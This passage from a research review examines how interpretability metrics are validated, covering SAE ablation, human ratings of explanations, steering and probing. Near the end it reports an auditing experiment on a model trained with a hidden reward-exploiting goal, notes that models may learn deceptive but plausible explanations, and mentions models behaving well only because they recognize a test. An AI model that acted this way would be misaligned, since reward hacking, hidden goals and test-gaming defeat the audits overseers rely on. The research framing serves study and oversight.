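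output = p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for instance, the input *p* gives p·x = 3, so the latent's output is exactly *p*. This output is correct and needs one active latent instead of three, so L0 also improves. But the original layer doesn't treat *p* specially. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.9, the layer's first three outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1, while this latent alone would give 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The latent makes each output depend on all three inputs, although in the layer each output depends only on its own input.

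The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, reveals this error. In the toy model, the memorizing latent disappeared when a penalty was added for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. Olah presents this result as preliminary and warns that a transcoder may learn to manipulate its Jacobian. He adds that a perfect match may not be desirable in a real model, because one feature can be spread over many neurons that also represent other features.

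*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applied the Jacobian measure to six transcoders for real models. In late layers, the transcoders matched the original Jacobian less well than a sparse selection of the layer's own neurons did, scoring 0.1 to 0.2 lower in cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of their match came from latents that closely resembled individual neurons. The comparison detects a difference that comparing outputs alone could miss, but it doesn't show that the transcoders memorize inputs as in the toy model.

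Conversely, circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying a word from earlier in a sequence, using five Pythia models and words of different frequencies. The circuits for rare and common words contained different edges. But edges found only with words of one frequency also helped with words of other frequencies, and in the four larger models a shared core recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

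Counting the edges that a discovered circuit shares with a reference circuit can penalize an equally good circuit that uses different edges. Using a reference circuit that was planted during training reduces this risk, because the training discourages alternative routes, but a circuit that people found in an ordinary model is only one of several candidates.

### The token where researchers measure a latent

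Some circuits consist of SAE latents instead of attention heads, and researchers judge a latent's importance by ablating it. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, found a hidden choice in this procedure. At token *t* (a word or part of a word), ablation removes the latent's contribution from the model's activity:

h′ = h − a d

Here *a* is how active the latent is at that token and *d* is its decoder direction. The score is the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after. A latent is active at many tokens, and researchers usually measure its effect at the one where it is most active. The SAE determines which token that is, so researchers comparing two SAEs may measure the same latent at different tokens.

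To find out how often this happens, Noël trained six SAEs on each of two Gemma models. All six started from the same random weights, so that a given latent would mean the same thing in each. They differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate or the order of the data. Any two SAEs had the same top token for only 13.9 percent of latents in one model and 11.3 percent in the other. Choosing at random among the tokens where each latent was active would have given 3.5 percent agreement in the first model. Agreement fell with more data because there were more tokens to choose from.

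This affects comparisons between SAEs. Noël divided the variation in measured effects into parts, one of which reflects disagreement between SAEs about particular latents. The table gives its share of the variation for the same latents, measured in two ways:

| Model | Each SAE's own top tokens | Tokens shared by all six SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.9% | 2.4% |

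Most of the apparent disagreement came from measuring in different places. This had also misled Noël, who concluded in an earlier version of the paper that causal importance is not a property of the latent, then withdrew the conclusion after controlling for the token.

Requiring the latent to be active on the shared tokens in all six SAEs excluded 45 percent of latents in one model and 65 percent in the other. The choice of token tended to matter more for the excluded latents. For Gemma-3-1B, the size of the improvement is uncertain because a different rule for choosing shared tokens gave 6.3 percent instead of 2.4 percent. The six SAEs also had far less training than published ones, but the underlying problem occurs in published SAEs too. Among six that Google released for one model, no pair agreed on the top token for more than 48 percent of matched latents.

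Differences between tokens for the same latent and the same SAE accounted for 67.4 percent of the variation, more than the latent, the SAE and their interaction combined. An effect measured at one token is therefore an unreliable estimate of the latent's importance at other tokens, even if every SAE is measured at that same token. Noël could not explain the differences, since a token's position and the latent's activity there accounted for almost none of them.

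How a score is scaled can also reverse a conclusion. Noël found that ablating the rarest latents of a trained SAE had about 0.68 times the effect of ablating equally rare latents in a random baseline. When Noël divided each effect by the size of the change that ablation made to the model's activity, the ratio rose to 1.69.

Noël recommends reporting which tokens were used and how many, and suggests that a distribution over tokens may describe a latent better than a single number. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) studies image models. It removes a latent's contribution from every token of an image and measures the change in the output at every token, which avoids having to choose a location.

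## Human ratings of explanations and what they measure

Circuit experiments can reveal how a score depends on the testing procedure, but not whether an explanation is any use to a person. Human studies can, although papers often merge four different measurements under names such as "plausibility" or "explanation quality":

| Measurement | What people do | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with marked reasons | Mark the words that justify an answer | The marked words |
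| Felt satisfaction | Rate the explanation on a questionnaire | None |
| Simulatability | Use the explanation to predict the model's other answers | What the model actually answers |
| Decision quality | Use the explanation to judge or choose an answer | The right answer |

Only simulatability compares the explanation with anything the model does, so only it bears directly on faithfulness.

### Agreement with the reasons people mark

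The usual overlap scores, such as intersection over union and the token-level F1 score, come from the ERASER benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. The conflict between attention and LIME on film reviews also appears on other datasets in the benchmark. Attention agreed best with the human markings on five of the seven datasets, but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on all seven. On a set of commonsense questions, even a random ordering of the words agreed with people better than LIME did (0.594 against 0.544), although LIME's comprehensiveness was three times as high. These questions are short and people probably marked much of each one, so almost any ordering scores well on agreement.

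Overlap with the words people mark doesn't measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Suppose a classifier has learned only that films by Spielberg get good reviews. It labels "Spielberg's latest is brilliant" positive, and people mark "brilliant" as the evidence for that label. A faithful explanation highlights only "Spielberg's", so it scores 0 for overlap. A method that ignores the classifier and always highlights words of praise or blame scores 1.

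Now suppose a better classifier uses the marked words on a share *s* of reviews and a director's name on the rest. The faithful method scores *s* on average, while the method that ignores the classifier still scores 1. The faithful method can tie only if the classifier uses the words people marked on every review.

The overlap scores can also rank two models in opposite orders. DeYoung and colleagues trained one version of a model, made up of a selector and a predictor, with the human markings and another version without them. Both versions classified film reviews about equally well. Without the markings, F1 based on intersection over union fell from 0.124 to 0.012, but token-level F1 rose from 0.285 to 0.322.

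Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that a single set of human reasons is often a poor standard for judging explanations, and they want researchers to accept several valid explanations and record the raters' expertise. People who label hate speech may give different reasons for the same label, and medical jargon may convince a layperson when a doctor would spot an error in it.

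### Satisfaction with empty explanations

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used placebic explanations, which look like explanations but add no information, as a kind of null control for satisfaction ratings. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment in which people accepted empty excuses for small inconveniences.

The study's 189 participants, in three equal groups, chose the ages at which fictional people should claim US Social Security pensions. A calculator determined the best ages. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best age after each one. Two of the groups also read an explanation. For a person who should claim at 70, the placebic explanation was that claiming at 70 pays the most in the long run. The useful explanation, which the study calls actionable, was that somebody with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. All three groups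 then took a test of ten new cases without help.

| Explanation in practice | Average test error (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.52 |

The actionable group did clearly better than the placebic group (p = 0.0025). Its lead over the group with no explanation was less certain (p = 0.07), though it earned significantly more in bonuses for accuracy. Yet the two groups that read explanations were similarly satisfied with the AI agent that provided them, with ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

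This is good evidence that satisfaction ratings can miss a real difference in what people learn, but the wording of the questions partly explains why. Two of the three statements about satisfaction with the agent concerned enjoying the agent or the collaboration, and only one mentioned explanations. Ratings on another scale, which asked whether the explanations had helped, favoured the actionable explanations by about 0.3 standard deviations. That difference wasn't significant, but a study of this size would detect a true difference of 0.3 only about four times in ten. Ratings on this scale also correlated with test error at −0.32, compared with −0.07 for satisfaction with the agent. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that people rated the explanations higher because they had done well, but the same correlation would appear if people gave higher ratings because they had learned more from the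 explanations. Asking people whether an explanation helped may therefore be somewhat informative, even if asking whether they enjoyed it is not.

### Six scales or one impression?

Questionnaires often ask about several qualities at once, but people may not be able to tell them apart. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a study of fake product reviews. For each of six reviews, 166 participants compared an explanation written by ChatGPT with one that highlighted words in the review, which produced 996 ratings. They compared the two on 13 statements covering understandability, satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and cognitive load (mental effort). On a scale from −2 to 2, participants favoured the written explanations on every quality, by 0.83 to 1.33 points.

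The scales passed the usual checks of convergent validity. Answers to statements on the same scale agreed well, with Cronbach's alpha between 0.71 and 0.88. The average variance extracted, the share of the variation in a scale's answers that its common factor explains, ranged from 0.59 to 0.79, above the usual minimum of 0.50.

They failed the discriminant check. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) compares the correlations between statements on different scales with the correlations between statements on the same scale:

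HTMT(A, B) = average correlation between A's and B's statements / √(average correlation within A × average correlation within B)

An HTMT near 1 means that statements correlate about as strongly across the two scales as within them. Researchers usually want a value below 0.85 or 0.90. The trust and satisfaction scales had two statements each, and their reported alphas imply correlations within the scales of about 0.71 and 0.75. The HTMT was 0.95, so the average correlation across the scales must have been about 0.69. An answer about trust therefore predicted an answer about satisfaction almost as well as it predicted the other answer about trust.

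All ten pairs of scales that excluded cognitive load exceeded 0.85, and the highest value was 0.99, for satisfaction and understandability. Naveed and colleagues attribute the overlap to a halo effect, in which one general impression influences every answer. They kept all six scales in their analysis but treated differences between them as provisional. Five of their six significant results are better read as one result, that people strongly preferred the written explanations.

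Cognitive load was an exception, with HTMT values of only 0.21 to 0.36, but the wording of its statements may partly explain these low values. They were the only negative statements, such as that an explanation was more mentally demanding, yet the answer options still ranged from one format being "much better" to the other being "much better". Some participants may have been unsure which end to choose, which would also lower the correlations.

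None of the scales measures whether the written explanations were faithful. One understandability item was the statement that the explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent, but participants had no way to check this. Naveed and colleagues had prompted ChatGPT to use the cues that ten interviewees relied on to spot fake reviews, such as excessive detail or a promotional tone, and did not try to reproduce the classifier's logic. The highlighted words came from a different classifier.

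### Predicting the model's answers

Simulatability gives people something to check. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, developed a version called counterfactual simulatability, which uses new questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly. The score is:

precision = predictions that match the model's answers / questions for which the explanation implies an answer

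GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca, because most people there don't eat pork. That explanation is coherent and factually correct, but when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, GPT-4 answered "no". On yes-or-no questions of this kind, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77 to 84 percent. Precision does detect bad explanations, since it fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent when Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen.

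Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate the plausibility of the same explanations. Across four explanations of each answer, plausibility and precision correlated at 0.01, while different raters' plausibility scores correlated at 0.39. Noise is unlikely to be hiding a strong relation, because even if precision had a reliability of only 0.05, correcting for noise in both measures would raise the correlation to about 0.09. However, the four explanations came from two related models, so people might still find much worse explanations less plausible.

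Precision alone doesn't show whether an explanation helped, because people may predict many answers correctly without one. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 participants predict GPT-4's answers to variations on a question, first without explanations and then with them. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 14 more correct answers in 700. Hong and Roth consider this a modest improvement, but a gain that small could easily be chance. Some of the increase in confidence may also have come from seeing the questions a second time, since no comparison group answered twice without explanations.

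The results also depended on how the new questions were written. Accuracy rose by 6 points on questions with added background facts and fell by 2 points on questions GPT-3.5 had written. In their notes, participants who predicted well often found a rule in the explanation and applied it to the new question. Others focused on a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to GPT-4's answer.

Language models benefit more from explanations than these participants did. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations improved other models' predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best ones corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is evidence that models' explanations contain information about their behaviour, but it doesn't show that people can use it. Hong and Roth's model judges gained about 15 to 30 points from explanations, while people gained 2, and a judge's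 predictions matched people's only about 60 percent of the time.

A faithful explanation can also score badly on simulatability. Chen and colleagues point out that a full list of a model's weights describes the model perfectly, but nobody could use the list to predict an answer. An explanation that helps people predict answers well may still describe the wrong internal process.

### Predicting when a latent is active

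People can also predict activity inside a model. The usual automated interpretability score tests a written description of an SAE latent, so a low score may reflect an obscure latent or just a bad description. Paulo and Belrose (2026) remove the description in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability without Explanations*. In their main test, intruder detection, a person or language model sees five short texts with some words highlighted and tries to pick the only one that does not activate the latent. Guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time.

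People found the intruder 64 percent of the time, averaged over 105 latents, and 78 percent of the time when the other four texts activated the latent most strongly. Across latents, their accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Paulo and Belrose also tried example embedding, a score that takes less computation. It uses a small model to convert texts to lists of numbers, then measures whether the texts that activate a latent are close together. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each of four automatic scores and people's accuracy at finding intruders.

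| Automatic score | Needs a written description? | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection | No | 0.75 |
| Example embedding | No | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing (do the highlighted words fit the description?) | Yes | 0.77 |
| Detection (does the text activate the latent?) | Yes | 0.48 |

Intruder detection removes the description, which makes the test simpler and avoids many arbitrary choices, but fuzzing scores matched human judgement just as well. Fuzzing's result is the more impressive one, because people and models did exactly the same task in intruder detection, so shared method variance should favour intruder detection.

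The human standard is also narrow, because Paulo and Belrose did the ratings themselves and rated only 10 to 20 sets of texts for most latents. The human accuracy for a typical latent therefore has a standard error of over 10 percentage points. On 40 latents that two people rated, their scores correlated with each other at 0.87, while Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

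These results support intruder detection as a measure of whether people can see what the texts that activate a latent have in common. Like other scores based only on a latent's activity, it can't show how the latent affects the output or whether the model learned the pattern.

### Judging whether an answer is right

An explanation can help somebody predict what a model will do without helping them notice its mistakes. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations help people notice mistakes. Five groups of 25 high school graduates saw DeepSeek R1's answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, half of which were wrong.

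| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 53 | 53.8 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65 | 52 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 75 | 58 | 58.3 |
| Full reasoning | 76 | 55 | 60.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 | 60.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't support this well. Full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2, and people were as accurate overall with it as with two-sided arguments. The paper's measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation (47.3 percent). With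 200 judgements per group, the difference in accuracy between two groups has a standard error of about 5 points, so even the largest gap could be chance. Two-sided arguments look promising mainly because only they noticeably reduced acceptance of wrong answers.

Participants rated the reasoning and its summary as the least helpful for understanding how R1 reached its answer, although the full reasoning tied for the highest accuracy. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the two-sided arguments after R1 had answered, so they could help people judge an answer without describing how R1 produced it.

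### Plausibility as a goal

The best reason to pursue plausibility for its own sake is that an explanation can be an argument about the world as well as a description of a model. If a written explanation flags a product review because the reviewer bought the same toy for a daughter's Christmas and a son's birthday, a shopper can read the review and decide whether that is suspicious. Whether the argument is sound depends on the review, regardless of what the classifier did. Naveed and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation nobody can follow gives only a false sense of transparency. They call for testing both whether an explanation fits the model and whether it fits the evidence about the case.

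Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly suggest treating a language model's explanations as arguments for people to weigh. For example, a medical model could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. But they don't regard usefulness as a substitute for faithfulness, because a false account of the model may mislead people who act on it. An engineer who wants to repair the classifier needs a faithful explanation, even though a shopper doesn't.

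### Plausibility as evidence of faithfulness

Using plausibility as evidence of faithfulness is much harder to defend, because people who read an explanation can't see the computation it is supposed to describe. According to *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), Jacovi and Goldberg held that faithfulness, unlike plausibility, can be evaluated without human judgement.

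Few recent experiments measure both the plausibility and the faithfulness of the same explanations. *LExT* (2025) scored six models' explanations of medical answers. Llama and Gemma did well on both properties, two models did badly on both, and MMed-Llama3 and BioMistral were highly plausible but less faithful. No model was faithful but implausible, so the two properties tended to occur together to some extent across these models. This could be because more capable models are better at both. Even so, the more plausible of two explanations by the same model may not be the more faithful one, and Chen and colleagues' correlation of 0.01 suggests that plausibility is a poor guide to which one is.

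Language models' explanations may also be too uniformly plausible for ratings to distinguish them. For *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), three graduate students rated models' explanations from before and after training intended to make them more consistent with the models' decisions. The average rating was 2.92 out of 3 before training and 2.88 after. The paper rightly treats the ratings as a check on readability, not faithfulness.

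Plausibility ratings can be weak evidence of faithfulness. Suppose that half of a model's explanations are faithful, and that people find 95 percent of the faithful ones and 90 percent of the unfaithful ones plausible. An explanation rated plausible then has a 51 percent chance of being faithful, up from 50 percent before the rating. A rating of implausible is more informative, since it lowers the chance to 33 percent, but only 7.5 percent of explanations receive one.

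Optimizing for the ratings could make this worse. Chen and colleagues warn that training models on human approval may not make the models' explanations more precise, and *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) relays the concern that judging explanations by their plausibility might encourage deception. People's judgments of plausibility can also shift. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated the plausibility of answers shown alone or with a language model's arguments for them, against them or both, and the arguments swayed the ratings. If training teaches a model to make unfaithful explanations as convincing as faithful ones, plausibility will no longer be evidence of faithfulness.

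## Whether metric scores predict success on practical tasks

Practical tasks can be used to check a metric without relying on anyone's impression of an explanation. If the metric tracks something useful, methods that score higher on it should also do better on tasks that weren't used to design it. Psychologists call this predictive evidence and call the task result the criterion.

Predictive evidence is easy to confuse with evidence that one method beats another. Suppose three SAEs and a simple baseline each classify texts in two tasks:

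| | Metric score | Accuracy, task 1 | Accuracy, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 0.6 | 70 | 85 |
| SAE B | 0.7 | 75 | 80 |
| SAE C | 0.8 | 80 | 85 |
| Baseline | none | 90 | 75 |

The metric ranks the SAEs perfectly by accuracy on task 1, even though they all perform worse than the baseline. On task 2, where every SAE beats the baseline, the metric has no correlation with accuracy. Most published studies compare SAEs with baselines, which helps people decide whether to use an SAE but is much less useful for deciding whether to trust its metric scores.

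### Reconstruction and sparsity in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested whether better reconstruction at a given L0, the usual standard for new SAE designs, carries over to other evaluations. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with L0 from 20 to 1,000, and scored them on eight metrics. Their measure of reconstruction is:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

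H is the model's normal error in predicting the next word, H* is its error when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace the activity. If these errors are 2.0, 2.2 and 8.0, the SAE recovers 97 percent of the performance lost by zeroing. But an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every input perfectly with an L0 of 1 by giving each input its own latent, which would explain nothing.

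Among SAEs with an L0 below 100, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction, but at an L0 of 40 to 200 they ranked first on five of the eight metrics, including sparse probing, RAVEL and spurious correlation removal. They also ranked first on absorption, which detects latents with arbitrary gaps, such as a latent for words starting with S that misses 5 percent of them because other latents represent those words instead. Reconstruction still had some predictive value, since the oldest design, ReLU, reconstructed worst and also scored worse than every other design on four of the other metrics.

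The metrics conflict more clearly when SAEs of different sizes are compared. As SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the two popular scores, reconstruction and automated interpretability, generally improved for every design. But absorption got worse for every design (only slightly for Matryoshka), and most designs became worse at removing spurious correlations. Someone who looked only at the two popular scores would have concluded that larger SAEs were better in general.

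Sparsity isn't consistently related to the other metrics either. A lower L0 often improved interpretability, while a higher L0 improved scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

These results only partly measure practical success, because several of the "tasks" are themselves metrics. Karvonen and colleagues describe sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic, and Chanin's audit found that some of the others are noisy or penalize a perfect SAE. In an earlier paper, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues introduced automated versions of two of these tasks and supported them by showing that they distinguish between SAE designs. But a metric could do that by responding to an irrelevant difference.

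### Interpretability scores and steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, correlated a metric with a task directly. They trained 90 SAEs on three small models, using five designs and six levels of L0. The metric was automated interpretability, and the task was steering, which means pushing a model towards a topic by changing its activity as it writes:

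x′ = x + α m v

Here *v* is the decoder direction of one latent, *m* is a scale such as the latent's highest activity, and α is a strength that the researchers tune. A language model then rates the text from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the topic (C), follows the user's instruction (I) and reads fluently (F):

steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero.

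Across the 90 SAEs, interpretability and steering had a Kendall's tau of 0.30, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs. The relation depended on sparsity:

| L0 | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

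With 15 SAEs at each sparsity level, chance alone produces correlations between about −0.37 and 0.37 in 95 percent of cases, so only the first is clearly above zero. The six correlations average 0.17, which suggests that part of the overall correlation comes from differences in sparsity.

Method variance may also have raised the correlation, because both scores depend on a language model's description of each latent, and a wrong description would lower both. Noise would lower the correlation, and the steering scores were probably noisy, since they averaged only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2. Even so, a team choosing between two SAEs for steering should try steering with both rather than rely on their interpretability scores.

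Wang and colleagues also report that the correlation disappears once they select the latents that most change the model's confidence in its next word. I don't think their analysis supports this. They correlated interpretability with the percentage gain in steering score from the selection, not with the score after it, and found a correlation of −0.07. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The second SAE steers better both before and after, but its gain is 100 percent, compared with 200 percent for the first. A metric that ranked the two correctly both times would still correlate negatively with the gain.

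### Detecting a topic and steering towards it

A latent that detects a topic well might also seem the best one for steering towards it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both abilities in two Gemma models, using 500 topics at each of four layers. These are some of the average results:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
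| LoRA (trains a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trains one direction for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means takes a model's average activity on texts about a topic and subtracts its average activity on texts without that topic. It detects topics about as well as a linear probe but steers the model more than twice as well.

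The two SAE rows are the best test here of whether detection scores predict steering scores. Choosing latents by how well they detected the topic in training examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. One possible reason, suggested by Chanin's shuffled decoders, is that detection uses the encoder while steering uses the decoder. Across the eight methods in the study that use the model's internal activity for both tasks, average detection and steering scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.29, which could easily arise by chance with so few methods.

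SAEs did poorly in the comparison with baselines, partly because of their labels. Wu and colleagues took their topics from automatic descriptions of SAE latents. The other methods could learn a topic from new examples, but an SAE had to use the latent that came with the description, even if the description was wrong.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore tried better labels. They matched latents to users' tags on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still worse than prompting.

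That is a real improvement, but "on par with LoRA" overstates it. Jørgensen and Hansen compared their scores with the published LoRA results instead of running LoRA on the new topics, which were probably easier, since prompting scores rose too. They also kept only the best 50 matches from an SAE with 131,000 latents. This shows that some latents steer well, but someone who needs to steer towards a particular topic may not find a latent for it.

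Jørgensen and Hansen's results are more encouraging, since they suggest that matching human tags predicts steering to some extent. Removing their filter for latents that affect the model's output made little difference. Latents that matched human tags steered better than random latents when both groups kept their original labels. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the matching partly on steering results, but they kept four of the forums and one of the two layers out of the tuning.

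### SAEs as classifiers

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help to train probes. They used 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on Gemma-2-9B's activations, and a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 SAE latents that differed most between the two classes.

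Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset on separate validation data, then compared test scores with and without SAE probes among the options. Choosing by test score would have favoured whichever side had more attempts. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Adding them did not improve average performance when there were few examples or when one class was rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression on the model's raw activity, SAE probes did no better when some labels were wrong, and often generalized worse to a different kind of text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but 0.64 after the researchers translated the phrase into French.

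The choice of baseline mattered a lot. SAE probes won on 2.2 percent of datasets when all probes used only the last token. Letting the SAE probes use the whole text raised that share to 19.6 percent, but giving the baselines a good way to use the whole text lowered it to 8.7 percent.

In the same study, wider SAEs made hardly any difference to probing, and SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes, so a "better" sparsity score went with worse performance. Probing improved slightly, but not significantly, across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. In a blog post about the study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels conclude that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for performance on useful tasks. The trend over time only weakly supports this, because newer designs, such as Matryoshka SAEs, the newest of the eight, don't always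 reconstruct better.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a task more relevant to safety, detecting whether a user intends harm. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which used jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks. They hoped a probe using only a few meaningful latents would ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

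Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on new prompts that differed from the training data. Probes that used a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. Those that used about 20 latents did well on prompts similar to the training data but distinctly worse on the new ones, and further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on the new prompts, so the SAE had probably lost relevant information. Partly because of these results, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

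In one version of the chat training, they also reset some of the latents to random values first. This lowered automated interpretability compared with their earlier chat SAEs, but improved the probes. They suggest that the new latents had little time to train, and that the old ones had contributed to the interpretability score without helping with this task.

Smith and colleagues also criticize the usual practice of averaging interpretability over randomly chosen latents. If 99 clear latents are each active on 1 percent of words and one obscure latent is active on every word, then 99 percent of the latents are clear, but about half of those active on a typical word are obscure. The researchers therefore tried weighting each latent by how often it is active.

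Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that these probing experiments don't really test SAEs, because even an SAE that split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts might not make probes generalize better. He argued that the experiments instead test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that this could be false for reasons unrelated to SAEs. I find this convincing as a defence of SAEs' accuracy but less so as a defence of their usefulness, because people want to detect harmful intent and a method that needs less compute did it better.

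### Success without a faithful explanation

A shortcut can also solve a task without explaining the model. Prompting won the steering comparison but reveals nothing about the model's internal activity. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated human from AI text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was mostly active on punctuation, and the AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. Another latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic description, "names of researchers and scientific authors", was wrong.

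Marks describes an early success for SAEs in which researchers removed gender-related latents so that a classifier would predict people's professions without relying on gender. Deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so success on that task is weaker evidence for the SAE's account of the model than it first seemed.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes how this can happen with a single neuron. Suppose every doctor in a dataset is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to men and one that responds to doctors would behave identically on this data, so both explanations would score equally well on any task built from it. Only new cases, such as a female doctor, can distinguish the two explanations. Lee and colleagues want explanations to make predictions that could be wrong and to hold up outside the data that suggested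 them.

Practical success is therefore better evidence of faithfulness when the task requires predicting something about the model itself. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, one commenter suggested predicting whether a model will refuse a request when the model has read only part of the request. An SAE might have found the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the one in the dataset's labels. The SAE would then score lower at classifying prompts against those labels, but the model's concept might be the right one for predicting refusals.

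### Finding a planted goal

Auditing experiments come closer to how safety researchers hope to use interpretability. One group trains a model to have a hidden goal, and another group tries to find it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score models' answers during training, then asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal, using SAEs among other tools, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

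This experiment shows that auditors can find a planted goal, but not that they need SAEs to do it. Marks, who worked on it, later noted that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was also a good baseline. Auditors who find the goal by searching the training data succeed without explaining the model's internal computation.

Neither this audit nor any of the SAE comparisons tests whether tools with better metric scores help auditors more. To test this, researchers could give comparable teams different SAEs with known scores, have them audit the same models, and withhold the training data so that the teams can't search it instead of using the SAE. If metric scores correlated with auditing success at 0.3, a study would need about 85 SAEs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the correlation. Each SAE would need several audits because success also depends on the auditors.

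## The evidence a safety case would need from a metric

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) sets out four ways to argue that an advanced AI system will not cause a catastrophe. The system may be incapable of causing one, outside controls may prevent one, the system may be trustworthy despite being capable, or credible AI advisers may vouch for the system. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) ties any such argument to a stated context of use. Interpretability matters most to the argument from trustworthiness, since a capable system could behave well only because it recognizes a test.

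Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives an example of such an argument. It divides its case about misalignment into eight claims, one of which is that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely. Four arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way Anthropic trained the models in question, and an assessment of the models' alignment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on the arguments not all failing for the same reason. Evaluation awareness could be such a reason, and the report lists as a limitation that it may be more common than Anthropic believes.

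An interpretability result could support three different claims in a case like this:

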